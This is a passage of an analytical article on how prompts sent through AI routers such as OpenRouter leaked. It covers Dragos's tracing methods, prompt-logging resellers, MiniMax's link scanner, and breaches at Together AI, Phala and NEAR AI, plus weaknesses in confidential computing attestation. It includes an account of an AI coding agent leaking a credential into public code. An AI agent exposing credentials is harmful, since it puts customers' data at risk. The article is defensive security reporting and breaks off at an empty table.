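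The first was an image link. Many models accept pictures, and an application can often send a picture's web address instead of the file. Some system along the route then has to download the picture before the model can process it. Dragos used links to its own server, which recorded the time and the network address of each system that fetched a picture.

This method misses some companies in the chain. A company that passes the link along as text never contacts Dragos's server. If a company downloads the picture and forwards the file instead, the method can't detect the companies after it, because they receive no link to fetch.

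Dragos also sent slightly faulty requests. If a request contains a setting that the model doesn't support, the router forwards it without checking, the company running the model rejects it, and the router wraps that company's error message in its own. If a third company is in between, the reply has three layers, and the innermost comes from the company running the model. The format or wording of each layer can reveal whose software wrote it.

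The fault has to be small, because if the router detects it, the router rejects the request without passing it on and Dragos learns nothing about the companies behind the router. A company can also hide its supplier by replacing the supplier's error message with a general one, such as "request failed".

The error messages show the order of the hops, and the image link shows addresses and times, so each method provides some information the other lacks. Neither would detect a company that downloads no images and leaves no mark on error messages. Traceroute normally shows a blank line for a machine that doesn't answer, but these methods show no gap for a company they miss, so a trace that finds two hops shows only that there were at least two.

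### Two thousand routes, several hundred with an unknown system

Dragos traced roughly two thousand routes, and several hundred of them passed through a system that the researchers couldn't identify. If "several hundred" means between 300 and 700, that is 15% to 35% of the routes. The share of customers' requests that pass through an unknown system could be much lower or higher, because a rarely used route counts as much as a busy one. The tests covered widely used AI services in general, so the figures don't give a rate for OpenRouter.

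The several hundred unidentified systems weren't necessarily hidden by providers, and some may belong to companies that the customer already knew about. Public registers usually name the company that owns a network address, often a large cloud company, rather than whoever rents the machine. A provider that downloads images through a rented server could therefore look just like an unknown reseller. Some of the systems that Dragos did identify may also belong to companies that nobody had mentioned to the customer.

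A trace also can't show whether a system stored the request. A machine that deletes the prompt after a second leaves the same entry in Dragos's log as one that keeps it for years. A later event can sometimes reveal that something was stored. If someone fetches the image again several weeks later, for example, somebody must have kept at least the link.

A router that chooses by price and availability may also send the next request somewhere else, so a trace is only a rough guide to where later requests will go.

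Traces are therefore most useful together with planted secrets. A trace can show that a company is on the route, and the use of a planted password shows that somebody read the text. OpenRouter's promised check of network paths will miss the same things if it relies on traces alone, but OpenRouter can also require its providers to disclose which companies they use.

### One request through three companies

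Suppose the retailer's complaint tool sends a prompt to a router. The router passes it to a reseller, which sells access to models it doesn't run. The reseller buys the response from a host, whose servers run the model. Each connection uses the same kind of encryption that protects online banking.

1. The tool encrypts the prompt and sends it to the router. The router decrypts it, because the model's name, the retailer's restrictions and the complaint itself all arrive in one message. The router picks the reseller and replaces the retailer's access key with its own.
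2. The router encrypts the request again and sends it to the reseller. The reseller decrypts it, checks the router's account, measures the text for billing and puts in its own key for the host.
3. The reseller encrypts the request a third time and sends it to the host, which decrypts it so that the model can read it.
4. The response returns the same way, and the reseller and the router each decrypt it before passing it on.

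The encryption has worked at every step, so anyone listening on the connection between two companies can't read the text. But each connection ends inside a company, where the text is readable again.

An extra hop in a traceroute rarely matters, because the machines listed mostly pass along encrypted data that they can't read. But an extra hop in an AI request means another company holds the customer's name, address and order history.

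The retailer could in principle encrypt the complaint so that only the host could read it, though ordinary requests don't work this way. The host would have to support the encryption, and the router and the reseller would have to forward text they couldn't measure for billing or convert into another format.

### Where a privacy promise stops

Suppose the retailer restricts the request to ZDR. The router then selects the reseller, which has promised not to store prompts. The reseller deletes the complaint as soon as it has returned the response.

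The host, however, has a contract only with the reseller. If that contract lets the host keep prompts for 30 days, it can keep the complaint that long. The retailer's prompt could then be stored without any of the three companies breaking a promise.

The restriction can also get lost for a technical reason. It is a setting in the router's own interface, and the router may use it only to choose where to send the request, without including it in the message to the reseller. Even if the router does include it, the reseller's software may ignore a setting it doesn't recognise, or fail to translate it into the form the host uses.

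The promise covers the host only if the reseller arranges it. The reseller could sign a contract that forbids the host to store prompts, or use an account at the host with storage switched off. The contract gives the reseller grounds for complaint if it discovers a breach, while the account setting, if it works, should prevent storage. The retailer normally sees neither the contract nor the setting, so it relies on the router to have asked the right questions and on the reseller to have answered them truthfully.

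*Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026), a German blog post about the research, describes ZDR as a promise from the last company in the chain to the first, which neither can check without a lot of effort. The point about checking seems right, since Dragos needed two million prompts. But calling it a promise to the first company is too generous when someone has resold the request, because the host in this example has promised the retailer nothing and may not know that the retailer exists.

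### Sellers who logged and read prompts

The clearest case of prompts reaching the wrong reader came from a marketplace where resellers offer access to AI models and each request goes to the cheapest offer. Dragos found sellers there who listed a model at the lowest price, turned on request logging and waited for prompts.

None of this required a break-in, because the marketplace had delivered the prompts to the seller and request logging is an ordinary function that engineers use to find faults. A company that watches only for intruders would not have detected the logging.

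The October attackers seem to have used software, but the people who used secrets from marketplace requests worked by hand. According to KBY Technologies, they were individuals, apparently connecting from home, who clicked the links and made guesses at login pages. One of them, using a Mac on a home connection in France, tried to log in to a server as "root", the account with full control of a machine, by typing in passwords that had appeared in two prompts.

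A home address is weak evidence by itself, because criminals can hide their location by routing traffic through other people's home connections. The typing is stronger evidence, since an organised thief with thousands of prompts would probably have automated the logins. These logins look more like the work of curious or opportunistic individuals.

It is less certain that the person who typed the passwords was always the seller. Someone who had bought the seller's logs or broken into the seller's computer could also have typed them. The seller is the simplest explanation, and the difference hardly matters to the customer, because a stranger has read the prompt either way.

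The finding also does not measure the share of sellers who read prompts, because a seller who logged every request and quietly kept the text would have looked the same as one who logged nothing.

### Why the cheapest offer is risky

Sending each request to the cheapest seller makes the problem worse. An honest seller has to cover the cost of running the model or buying access to it. A seller who can make money from the prompts can charge less than that, so the marketplace sends that seller more traffic.

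Some sellers may have hardly any costs. According to KIberblick, Dragos found that part of the cheap capacity on such marketplaces runs on stolen keys, so someone else pays for the model. The October attackers tried to access AI models in the AWS accounts they had entered. That would be one way to obtain such capacity, but it doesn't show that they were connected to the marketplace.

A seller who uses a stolen key also sends the customer's prompt through the key owner's account. If the owner has turned on logging, the owner gets a copy of the prompt too. The customer has no contract with the owner, who may not know about the requests until the bill arrives.

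A low price doesn't prove that a seller reads prompts. The seller may have efficient hardware or spare capacity at night, or may be accepting a loss to attract customers. But a seller that charges well below the cost of running the model has to cover the difference somehow, and *Der Preis war nie das Modell* sensibly suggests asking where its money comes from. The post also quotes Moore's warning that if customers don't make the decision about where their prompts go, "the lowest price will make it for you".

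Dragos did not name the marketplace, and *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* points out that Dragos did not say it belonged to OpenRouter either. The published findings don't support a link between the marketplace and OpenRouter, though readers could easily assume one because OpenRouter also considers price when it picks an endpoint and the same articles covered both stories.

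### The router that forwarded requests to the marketplace

Some prompts may have reached these sellers from customers who had never used the marketplace. Dragos found a router that was forwarding part of its traffic there, and *Der Preis war nie das Modell* reports that the router's customers did not know. Even a customer who had carefully read the router's list of providers and its privacy policy could have had a prompt logged by someone running a server at home.

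The router's operator told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped, which implies that it had happened. The evidence for this hidden hop therefore goes beyond Dragos's reading of its own data. It is harder to confirm that the forwarding has stopped, because Dragos could test that only by sending more requests, and a sample might miss a small amount of forwarding. Stopping it also would not delete prompts that sellers had already logged.

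The operator's motive is unclear. A router that charges customers the usual price and buys from the cheapest seller keeps the difference. But a router might also use a marketplace as a reserve for when its regular providers are full, and a trace would look the same in both cases.

Requests can also go to an undisclosed company by mistake, as in Novita's routing error. StreamLake warned customers that third parties might have read or kept requests to two MiniMax endpoints, and blamed a fault in its scheduling configuration.

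## Links opened after requests to MiniMax models

Between July and October 2026, Dragos planted web links in prompts it sent to a Chinese AI lab's models, and found that the lab's systems opened the links in more than half of those prompts. Moore did not name the lab in his post, but Reuters later identified it as MiniMax. MiniMax said an automatic security system had opened the links. That explains most of what Dragos saw, but not how one link ended up in a workplace chat several weeks later.

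### Visits days after the request

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* reports that the lab's systems opened the links in about two-thirds of the requests Dragos had marked "no data collection" or ZDR. If the lab had applied the settings, that share should have been far lower than for unmarked requests, but it seems to have been no lower. The settings may have been lost on the way to the lab.

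송 reports that the visits usually came two or three days after the request. An AI service can have good reason to open a link while it is working on a request, since a model with a browsing tool may need to read the page before it answers. A visit two days later can't contribute to the answer, and since each link was unique, some system must have stored it in the meantime.

송 describes a late visit as a sign that someone stored the prompt and read it later, but a system that saved only the links would produce the same visits.

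Dragos saw the same visitor when sending prompts to US hosting companies that resell the lab's models. A customer who chose an American host to avoid sending data to a Chinese company could therefore have sent it to one anyway. iMagazine's *Badacz wysłał 2 miliony pułapek w promptach AI* (2026), a Polish news report, describes this as data leaking from the US to China despite the ZDR setting. The data reached a Chinese company, but most public evidence about where it went points to Singapore.

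Dragos recorded large US providers also opening links after requests, but the press accounts don't give the number of visits, the delay or the privacy settings of those requests, so it is hard to tell how unusual MiniMax was. A visit alone is weak evidence of wrongdoing. The case against MiniMax is based on the delay, the large share of prompts affected and the ZDR settings.

### OpenRouter's email to customers

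OpenRouter began emailing paying customers about MiniMax models on 21 November, and several developers posted the email on Hacker News. OpenRouter warned that third parties might have read the prompts and outputs. Someone had opened a researcher's test links 40 to 130 hours after the requests to the models finished. OpenRouter had removed the zero data retention label from the affected endpoints, and it advised customers to replace their keys.

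The email did not name the researcher, but the method and dates match Dragos's. It also reported evidence against a break-in. Nobody had used the planted AWS keys, although the thieves at other providers had tried such keys within hours. The same test with other models at the same providers had found no visits, with one exception that OpenRouter did not explain.

The links were opened in the same pattern whether OpenRouter sent the request to MiniMax directly or through Atlas Cloud, Novita or StreamLake. OpenRouter concluded that the problem lay with MiniMax and the companies that had forwarded requests to it. 송 points out that this conclusion depends partly on what those companies told OpenRouter.

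When OpenRouter sent the email, it had asked MiniMax for an explanation but had not received one. It could only repeat MiniMax's statement to StreamLake that MiniMax had used content moderation on its endpoint until 22 October and had then turned on zero data retention (ZDR). If this is accurate, ZDR was off at MiniMax for most of Dragos's test, while OpenRouter was marking the endpoints as eligible for it. A customer who restricted requests to ZDR in September could not have known this.

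### What Reuters reported

Reuters reported on 26 November that MiniMax was the company in Dragos's findings, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026). Apple had removed Talkie, a MiniMax app for chatting with AI characters, from its App Store the day before because of sexual content. Headlines paired the two stories, but nobody has established a technical link between them.

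*Невідомі отримали доступ до конфіденційних даних користувачів китайського AI-стартапу MiniMax* (2026), in the Ukrainian computer magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, summarised the Reuters report. The repeated visits after two or three days came from an internet connection in Singapore. They occurred only when a request reached MiniMax's own cloud, not when another company ran a MiniMax model on its own machines.

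This comparison is probably the most informative result of the test. If the model had caused the visits, they would also have occurred when other hosts ran it. If the hosts or the router had caused them, they should also have occurred with other companies' models, but the email says they did not, apart from the one exception. The remaining common factor is MiniMax's cloud.

Dragos also told Reuters about three observations that don't fit this regular pattern:

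- One secret link appeared several weeks later in a chat on Feishu, a workplace messaging service from ByteDance, and someone opened it from devices in Beijing and Shanghai.
- Dragos saw unusual network traffic from the Moscow region that was related to the planted links. The News International adds that the researchers couldn't confirm that anyone there had opened one.
- After the regular visits stopped on 22 October, someone tried to download private collections of software code mentioned in prompts to MiniMax. Dragos doesn't know who it was or whether they got the code.

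Some reports merged these observations with the main finding. For example, the Sentinel's *Chinese AI Services Spark Security Concerns Over Confidential Data Access* (2026) reported that someone had accessed confidential information weeks after users shared it. A delay of weeks was documented for the Feishu link, but Dragos's evidence suggests that links in the thousands of ordinary requests customers sent to MiniMax were opened within days.

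### MiniMax's reply

MiniMax published its notice on 24 November, two days before the Reuters report. MiniMax said its security monitoring system had extracted web links from some requests forwarded by other companies, stored the links in security logs and automatically opened some of them to check for threats. The requests included some that OpenRouter had identified as ZDR.

MiniMax said it had recorded only links and IP addresses and had not stored full conversations. It said it had switched off the mechanism on the forwarding paths it had confirmed and deleted the recorded links from its security logs. It also said that, apart from the opened links, it had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had reached third parties. It did not comment on the Feishu chat or the attempts to download code.

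MiniMax admits that it kept part of the text of ZDR requests and used it for its own purposes. Doing this to more than half of the prompts is hard to reconcile with OpenRouter's November definition of ZDR and clearly violates the stricter June definition.

MiniMax said it had switched off the mechanism on "confirmed" paths, but the mechanism may still run on paths that MiniMax hasn't identified. MiniMax also said it found no other disclosure in the requests it checked, but the accounts of the notice don't include how many requests it checked or how it chose them.

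Storing links alone can also do harm. Suppose a customer sends the retailer a link to a private album with photos of a damaged sofa, and the retailer's complaint tool includes it in the prompt. With many such links, anyone who has the link can see the photos. MiniMax's scanner would have downloaded the page, and anyone who could read the security log could have done the same. Opening some links also triggers an action, such as confirming a return, which a scanner could do by accident.

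### What an automatic scanner explains

A scanner would explain the regular visits well. Nobody would open links by hand from more than half of a large set of prompts over four months, and the visits came from Singapore, where MiniMax has data centres. A scanner running in MiniMax's cloud would also miss requests to companies that host the models themselves, as Dragos observed.

It is less obvious why a security system would wait two days. 송 cites the news site Startup Fortune, which argued that a content filter would open a link as soon as the prompt arrived, so a delay of days looks more like someone going through stored text. This argument works against a filter meant to block a dangerous request before the model answers, but it is weaker against the system MiniMax described, which logs links and could check them in batches later. Such a system could help find customers who abuse the service,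 but the delay would make it less effective because many malicious pages disappear within days.

The unused AWS keys are also consistent with a program that extracts only links. But this doesn't prove that MiniMax discarded the rest of each prompt, because an employee reading full prompts for content moderation would also have no reason to log in to somebody's AWS account.

MiniMax's two explanations don't match completely. It told StreamLake about content moderation, which normally means looking for forbidden or harmful text, but its public notice describes a search for security threats in links. One system could do both jobs, or there could have been two systems. Startup Fortune also reported that MiniMax had connected its storage of prompts with the content rules of China's internet regulator. If MiniMax stored whole prompts for that purpose, its later statement that it didn't keep full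 conversations would be wrong or would apply only to the link scanner. But the claim about the Chinese rules is third-hand, and MiniMax may have been referring to a different service.

MiniMax told StreamLake that it changed its settings on 22 October, and the regular visits stopped that day, which supports its account. MiniMax gave this date before OpenRouter sent its emails. It could still have learned the date from someone who knew Dragos's results, but the simplest explanation is that the visits ended because MiniMax turned something off.

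### The Feishu link and the attempts to download code

A scanner doesn't explain the Feishu link as easily, because someone, or some program, had put the link into a chat several weeks after Dragos sent it in a prompt that supposedly wasn't stored. Dragos could probably tell from its server's records that the link had been in a Feishu chat, because a program that opens a web page usually sends its name and sometimes the address of the page that contained the link.

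The Feishu visits could be a fairly harmless by-product of the scanner. Many companies have their security tools post warnings in a chat channel, and an analyst reviewing old log entries might also paste a suspicious link there to ask colleagues about it. Colleagues would then click the link to see what it was. In that case, people would have opened a customer's private link, but MiniMax's notice mentions only automatic visits.

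The chat may also have belonged to someone other than MiniMax. MiniMax is based in Shanghai, one of the two cities where someone opened the link, but many Chinese companies use Feishu, and the published accounts don't identify the chat's owner. If it belonged to another company, the link must have left MiniMax, which would be a more serious omission from the notice.

The Moscow traffic is the weakest of the three observations. Before a computer opens a web page, it looks up the numerical address for the site's name, and the owner of the name can often see the lookup. Dragos used unique server names, so it could have matched the traffic to a planted link from a lookup alone, which wouldn't confirm that anyone had opened the link. MiniMax's scanner might have sent links to an outside service that checks them for malware, and such services sometimes share links with security companies around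 the world. MiniMax hasn't said that it used one.

The attempts to download code are harder to explain as a threat check. A scan might open a repository's page, but downloading the code suggests that someone wanted its contents. The attempts also came after the regular visits had stopped. A repository's address is itself a link, so it could have come from MiniMax's log even if nobody had stored the rest of the prompt.

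If someone copied the list of links before MiniMax deleted it, that would explain all three observations. The copy could have gone to another team at MiniMax, an outside supplier or a thief. There is no direct evidence of a copy, and the observations may well have separate causes. But the scanner alone does not fully explain them, and MiniMax could have addressed at least the Feishu chat and the code downloads in its reply.

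### Records that could settle the dispute

MiniMax, Dragos and ByteDance probably hold most of the missing information.

| Open question | Useful record | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the scanner make all the visits from Singapore? | The scanner's record of pages it opened, matched with the visits to Dragos's server | MiniMax and Dragos |
| Did MiniMax keep more than links? | Storage settings and backups from before 22 October | MiniMax |
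| Who posted the link on Feishu? | The owner of the channel and the sender of the message | ByteDance, and the company that used the channel |
| Did someone copy the list of links? | A record of everyone who opened or exported the security log | MiniMax |
| Was anyone still collecting links after 22 October? | The dates of the prompts that mentioned the code collections | Dragos |

The last of these would be easy to publish. If Dragos sent all the prompts that mentioned the code before 22 October, an old list of links would be enough to explain the attempted downloads. If it sent some later, someone was still collecting links after MiniMax had supposedly stopped.

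MiniMax protected customers from further misuse by deleting the logged links, but the deletion may also have made the dispute harder to settle. An outside investigator can no longer compare the full list of links with Dragos's records unless MiniMax or someone else kept a copy. The record of who read the log may have survived, because companies often store such records separately.

MiniMax could also let an independent security company examine the scanner and publish the results. Neither OpenRouter nor MiniMax had released full logs when 송 wrote about the emails, and MiniMax's later notice described its findings but did not include the underlying records.

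### What Novita and Atlas Cloud told customers

OpenRouter's list of security announcements links to Novita's "Privacy notice regarding MiniMax requests on Novita". Novita had told OpenRouter that it forwarded these requests to MiniMax. Dragos saw no regular visits to links when other companies ran MiniMax's models on their own machines. Customers who sent the same prompt to the same model could therefore have had their links visited or not, depending on whether their provider forwarded the request or ran the model itself.

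Atlas Cloud, a US provider, had forwarded requests to MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to avoid processing in China. It said that MiniMax's explanation matched its own findings about visits to links after it had forwarded requests. This supports MiniMax's account of the scanner, but Atlas Cloud could see only its own side of the transfer, so it couldn't check whether MiniMax had stored more than links or whether anyone had copied the log.

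Choosing Singapore also protected customers less than they might have expected. A data centre's location determines where the model processes the prompt, but employees elsewhere may still be able to open the logs. If the Feishu channel belonged to MiniMax, at least one link from the service reached mainland China this way.

Atlas Cloud stopped sending requests to MiniMax and warned customers who had used MiniMax M3, M2.7 or M3.1 Flash on its platform. It told them to treat any secret they had sent to these models as exposed, to search their prompts and the models' outputs for keys, passwords and private links, and to revoke whatever they found. Outputs matter because a model may repeat a password from the prompt, for instance when it helps write a configuration file.

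Atlas Cloud's advice is reasonable, though it goes further than MiniMax's account requires. If the scanner recorded only links and IP addresses, passwords and keys in the same prompts should be safe, and Dragos's unused AWS keys are consistent with that. But customers have only MiniMax's word that it discarded the rest of the text, and replacing a key is usually a small inconvenience compared with the damage a thief could do with it.

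## What the providers reported about themselves

Dragos could see only what people did with its planted secrets. A provider can examine its own servers and logs, so it may report a cause that no outsider could have found. In November 2026, four inference providers (Together AI, Phala, NEAR AI and Fireworks AI) disclosed that someone had gained access to customers' data. OpenRouter's list of provider notices includes Together AI and Phala but not the other two.

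### Together AI's test samples

Together AI had saved samples of customers' prompts to test its software. Faisal reports that the samples came from requests to three models (MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6), mainly on 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July. Together kept them in a private repository on Hugging Face, a website where developers store AI models and data.

The company was also developing xorl, a program whose code is public. While working on xorl, an AI coding agent put a credential for the private repository into the public code. Together's automated scanning found the credential and the company reversed the change, but an outsider had already copied the credential and used it to download the samples. A copied credential keeps working until its owner cancels it, even if the change that exposed it is reversed.

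The outsider found and tested credentials in the samples, including Dragos's five decoys. Dragos began sending its prompts in July, so the decoys probably came from the July requests. When Together published its notice on 21 November, it was still checking whether the samples also contained real credentials or sensitive personal information.

Together's scanner found the exposed credential, but Faisal does not date the theft or say how the company learned that someone had used the credential. Dragos would have seen the decoys in use and may well have told Together. The notice came more than four months after the last main date of the samples, but Together may have known for only part of that time.

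Together hired an outside forensic firm, began working with law enforcement and made four changes:

- It now uses credentials that expire quickly or open only what a task needs, and does without keys where it can.
- It checks every proposed code change for credentials.
- It turns on ZDR by default for new accounts.
- It has revised its rules for using AI coding agents.

The first change addresses the cause most directly, because a credential limited to xorl's needs would not have given access to a store of customers' prompts. The second may come too late in some cases, because a proposed change to public code is usually visible to everyone as soon as someone submits it.

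### Whether the samples included ZDR requests

It is unclear whether any of the samples came from requests with ZDR. Together advised customers with sensitive prompts to turn on ZDR in their account settings, which suggests that the setting kept requests out of the samples, but Faisal's account contains no statement from Together confirming this. ZDR requests were stolen in the break-ins that Dragos found at three providers, but neither company has said that Together was one of them.

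If all the samples came from accounts without ZDR, Together may have kept its promises, and customers could have avoided the leak by changing a setting. If some came from ZDR requests, Together stored text it had promised not to store. Together said it had collected the samples "with authorization", but that could mean approval from its own managers rather than consent from customers.

Customers who reached Together through OpenRouter had less control. Unless they had connected their own Together key, their prompts arrived under OpenRouter's account, so they could not change Together's account settings and depended on whatever OpenRouter had arranged.

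The new default also applies only to new accounts. An existing customer who never opened the settings page may still have ZDR switched off.

### Fireworks AI and Notion's users

Fireworks AI, another company that runs models for others, disclosed its second security incident in November. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported on 11 November that the incident had exposed customer data and some chats with Notion AI, the assistant in the document app Notion. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coding tool Cursor and the transport company Uber were also affected.

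People who typed a question into Notion probably hadn't chosen Fireworks, and many wouldn't have known that it handled their text. OpenRouter users are in the same position when their provider forwards requests to another company.

The word "transcripts" suggests that someone took stored conversations, but an intruder could also get a transcript by copying a single live request. AI models don't remember earlier messages by themselves, so an assistant usually resends the whole conversation with each new question.

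### Hardware that hides prompts from the operator

Phala and NEAR AI both sell confidential computing, which uses special hardware to keep data unreadable to the server's operator. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA make chips for it. The protected part of the machine, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), encrypts the data in its memory so it can't be read from outside. Software inside the TEE can still read the prompt, because otherwise the model couldn't answer it.

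That software could itself save every prompt, so customers also need to know which program is running. The hardware therefore signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the program. Miller describes a check that works roughly like this:

1. The provider publishes its source code and a fingerprint of the finished program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. When the protected machine runs the program, the hardware signs a certificate containing the program's fingerprint.
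3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints.
4. If they match, the customer's software encrypts the prompt so that only the program inside the TEE can read it.

A provider can use this to support a ZDR promise. Anyone can read the public code to see whether it stores prompts, and the certificate shows that the provider is running that code. Phala's product page *Private Inference* advertised "verifiable, no-log routing" for OpenRouter's enterprise customers.

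After Dragos published its findings, Miller argued that a TEE should have stopped the attack if the provider had used it properly. This is true for an attacker who copies requests on arrival, because if the provider's first server only passes encrypted prompts to the TEE, an intruder on that server can't read them. OpenAI was also testing private inference in November, according to Miller. Phala and NEAR AI were already selling it, and intruders gained access to prompts at both.

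### Phala's server in developer mode

KIberblick reports that in the Phala incident, an attacker could read requests to a DeepSeek model from 21 October to 8 November. This is surprising because Phala offers only TEE-based services. Miller attributes the breach to the server running in a developer bypass mode. Developers use such modes to test software without all of its protections, and a provider should switch them off before handling customers' prompts.

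The attacker also needed a way into Phala's network. Miller, citing Phala's detailed follow-up to its preliminary report, writes that the attacker broke into the company's monitoring dashboard, which the TEE did not protect. Neither problem was a flaw in the chips.

There had been warnings about Phala before the October attack. *Is private inference real yet?*, a registry on Miller's website, recorded on 5 May that every Phala model it covered ran on a development version of the underlying software and let the operator log in remotely. Steve Phillips, an open source developer, had also reported that Phala's live traffic passed through software in a development mode. It isn't clear whether the attacker used the login described in May, but Phala had been running with weakened protections for some time.

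The registry noted that no check by the customer's software could close this gap. The certificate covered a setup that included the remote login, so the signature would have been valid, and a program that checked only for a match would have accepted the setup. An expert could have spotted the login by reading the published configuration.

The dates show when the attacker had access, but not how many prompts they read. OpenRouter sent Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day in the month up to 11 November, according to Miller. Only some of these would have gone to the breached server.

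OpenRouter's traffic to Phala stopped after 11 November, eleven days before OpenRouter announced that it had dropped three providers. The timing fits Miller's second-hand report that Phala was one of them, but it would also fit a pause that Phala requested while it investigated.

### NEAR AI's confidential mode

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on 9 November, attributes the break-in to a flaw in SGLang, an open source program that runs AI models and answers requests. The flaw let an intruder run code on one of NEAR AI's servers. NEAR AI's protections were switched on, but SGLang was inside the trusted execution environment (TEE), so on 8 November the intruder could have observed the requests that the server was processing and the prompts in them, even in confidential mode.

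The intruder also moved from that server into other systems, and took:

- names and email addresses of about 100 users of Private Chat, a product that NEAR AI had already marked for retirement, and plan and balance details for some of them
- chat history, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system that did not use the TEE

Logs also exposed two customers' keys for NEAR AI's cloud service. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had opened any stored Private Chat conversations or any uploaded files. It revoked the two keys, ended all user sessions, replaced its other credentials, took Private Chat offline and installed a fix for SGLang on all its servers.

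Miller's account puts more of the blame on NEAR AI. SGLang has a function for replacing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, while the program is running. This function can run data it receives as code, so administrators should protect it with a password. NEAR AI had never set one. Its proxy, a program that filters incoming requests, should still have kept outsiders from reaching the function, but a second bug let a request through. By this account, fixing SGLang alone would have left NEAR AI's missing password and faulty proxy in place.

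The two accounts also differ on timing. NEAR AI mentions only 8 November as a day when the intruder could have observed requests, while Miller says the attack happened between 6 and 8 November. The intruder may have spent the first two days looking for a way in, but if the malicious code was already running on 6 November, more customers' prompts were at risk than NEAR AI's report implies.

An outside company, teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had come close to finding the problem. It had been reviewing the published software since July. In August it noted that SGLang's control functions required no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them from the internet. It missed the function that could run code and the flaw in the proxy. The certificates worked correctly, but the software they identified had a security flaw.

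Some affected users may not know it. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) notes that NEAR AI told users who had not heard from it that they did not need to do anything. But NEAR AI had not said whether it contacted people whose requests had passed through the breached server. Those people could include users of Leo, the Brave browser's assistant, which runs chats with the GLM 5.3 Flash model in a TEE operated by NEAR AI. Miller's evidence for the missing password is a configuration file for the same model. The file does not establish which server the intruder entered, but it gives Leo's users good reason to ask whether their requests passed through that server.

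### How far confidential computing would help

Confidential computing can still be worth paying for, because it could protect prompts from a curious employee of the provider or from an intruder who reaches only the machines around the TEE. But Phala's case shows that a provider can advertise this protection without having it fully switched on, and NEAR AI's case shows that even a working TEE does not protect prompts from an attacker who gets into the software inside it.

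The certificates themselves can have weaknesses. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes one in WhatsApp's system for processing messages with AI. An attacker who broke into a TEE once could save its certificate and encryption keys, then reuse them indefinitely on a fake server anywhere, because customers' software could not detect that the certificate was old.

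The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes another attack, in which someone who controls the server hardware puts a device between the processor and its memory and feeds the processor old encrypted data. The thieves Dragos caught were working remotely, so they are unlikely to have used anything like this. But a dishonest operator could, and confidential computing is meant to keep operators out.

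A reseller can also undo the protection. Venice passes encrypted prompts to protected machines at other companies. The machine encrypts its answer with a key that is sent with the prompt but not covered by its encryption, and Venice's server rewrites that key each time. The security researcher KTibow pointed out that an insider at Venice, or anyone who broke into its server, could substitute their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had missed this. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these services share.

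Ordinary requests through OpenRouter have a similar limitation, because OpenRouter can read the prompt before the provider receives it, even if the provider runs the model in a TEE. The customer's software doesn't normally check the provider's certificate either.

### Stored data and data in use

A provider that stores no prompts protects past prompts from an intruder, but not the prompts its server is processing during the break-in (data in use). The four incidents differ in which kind of data was at risk.

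| Provider | Did someone take stored data? | Could someone read data in use? | Would storing no prompts have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Yes, prompt samples | No sign of it | Yes |
| Phala | No sign of it | Yes, requests to a DeepSeek model | No |
| NEAR AI | Yes, account details and the agents' chat history, settings and logs | Yes, requests on one server on 8 November | Only for the chat history and any prompts in the logs |
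| Fireworks AI | Probably, some Notion AI chats | Unclear | Probably |

Together AI's case best supports zero data retention, because under that policy the outsider would have found an empty repository. The best argument against relying on the policy alone is Phala's case.

NEAR AI's agents may have needed their chat history to continue a task from one day to the next, so storing nothing might not have been practical, but deleting old history sooner would have reduced the loss. A ZDR promise covers prompts and responses, not the names and email addresses that a company keeps to run its accounts.

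### How much to trust a provider's own account

The planted secrets could not have revealed most of these causes. Dragos could tell from five used decoys that somebody had read prompts sent to Together, but not that the text had come from a test repository or that a coding agent had published the credential. Usually only the provider can supply such details.

A provider reporting on itself has an interest in looking careful, so admissions that hurt its business are more believable than its reassurances. NEAR AI sells privacy that customers can verify, so it had little reason to falsely report that an intruder could have observed confidential requests. Together, which sells to software developers, had nothing to gain from blaming its own coding agent rather than an unusually clever attacker.

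The providers' reassurances call for more caution. Together said it had no reason to believe that the outsider had passed the samples on, and that it understood them to have been deleted, but only the outsider can know whether another copy exists. NEAR AI's finding that nobody opened stored conversations relies on logs, which an intruder with enough access can sometimes alter. NEAR AI also reported that its forensic review was complete only a day after the date it gave for the intrusion, but described its findings as those of the investigation "to date".

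Some of these statements can be checked against outside evidence. Miller could challenge NEAR AI's explanation because the company publishes its configuration files, which few providers do. Dragos's records provide a similar check on MiniMax. The company said it had kept only links, but according to The Hacker News, Dragos concluded that whoever posted one of those links in the Feishu chat was reading a stored copy of the full prompt.

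These reports also come only from providers that noticed or heard about a problem and decided to publish. Four incidents aren't enough to establish whether thieves take stored prompts more often than live ones. A provider that has published nothing isn't necessarily safer than Together or NEAR AI, since it may have had no incident, kept quiet about one, or kept records too poor to reveal one.

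## What teams that use OpenRouter can check and change

A team that uses OpenRouter needs to find out which of its past prompts may have leaked and decide where to send future ones. Checking the past prompts is more urgent, because a password stolen from one keeps working until someone changes it.

### Tracing past requests

A team can start by looking for an email from OpenRouter, which said it had notified all potentially affected customers. Not finding one is mildly reassuring, although the email may have gone to a former employee who opened the account. The emails about MiniMax models didn't identify individual prompts.

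To identify prompts, the team needs OpenRouter's activity log, which lists each request's time, model and provider. A team that never chose a provider will probably find many providers in the log. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* documentation, OpenRouter by default picks a provider at random for each request, favoring those that do well on price, speed and reliability. Providers that do much worse still get a small share of requests, so that OpenRouter notices when they improve. If a provider's share is 1%, the chance that it receives none of 1,000 separate requests is about 0.004%. If a team's tool is busy, nearly every eligible provider of a model it uses has probably received some of its prompts.

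The published incidents give some entries to search for:

| Provider in the log | Models | Dates |
|---|---|---|
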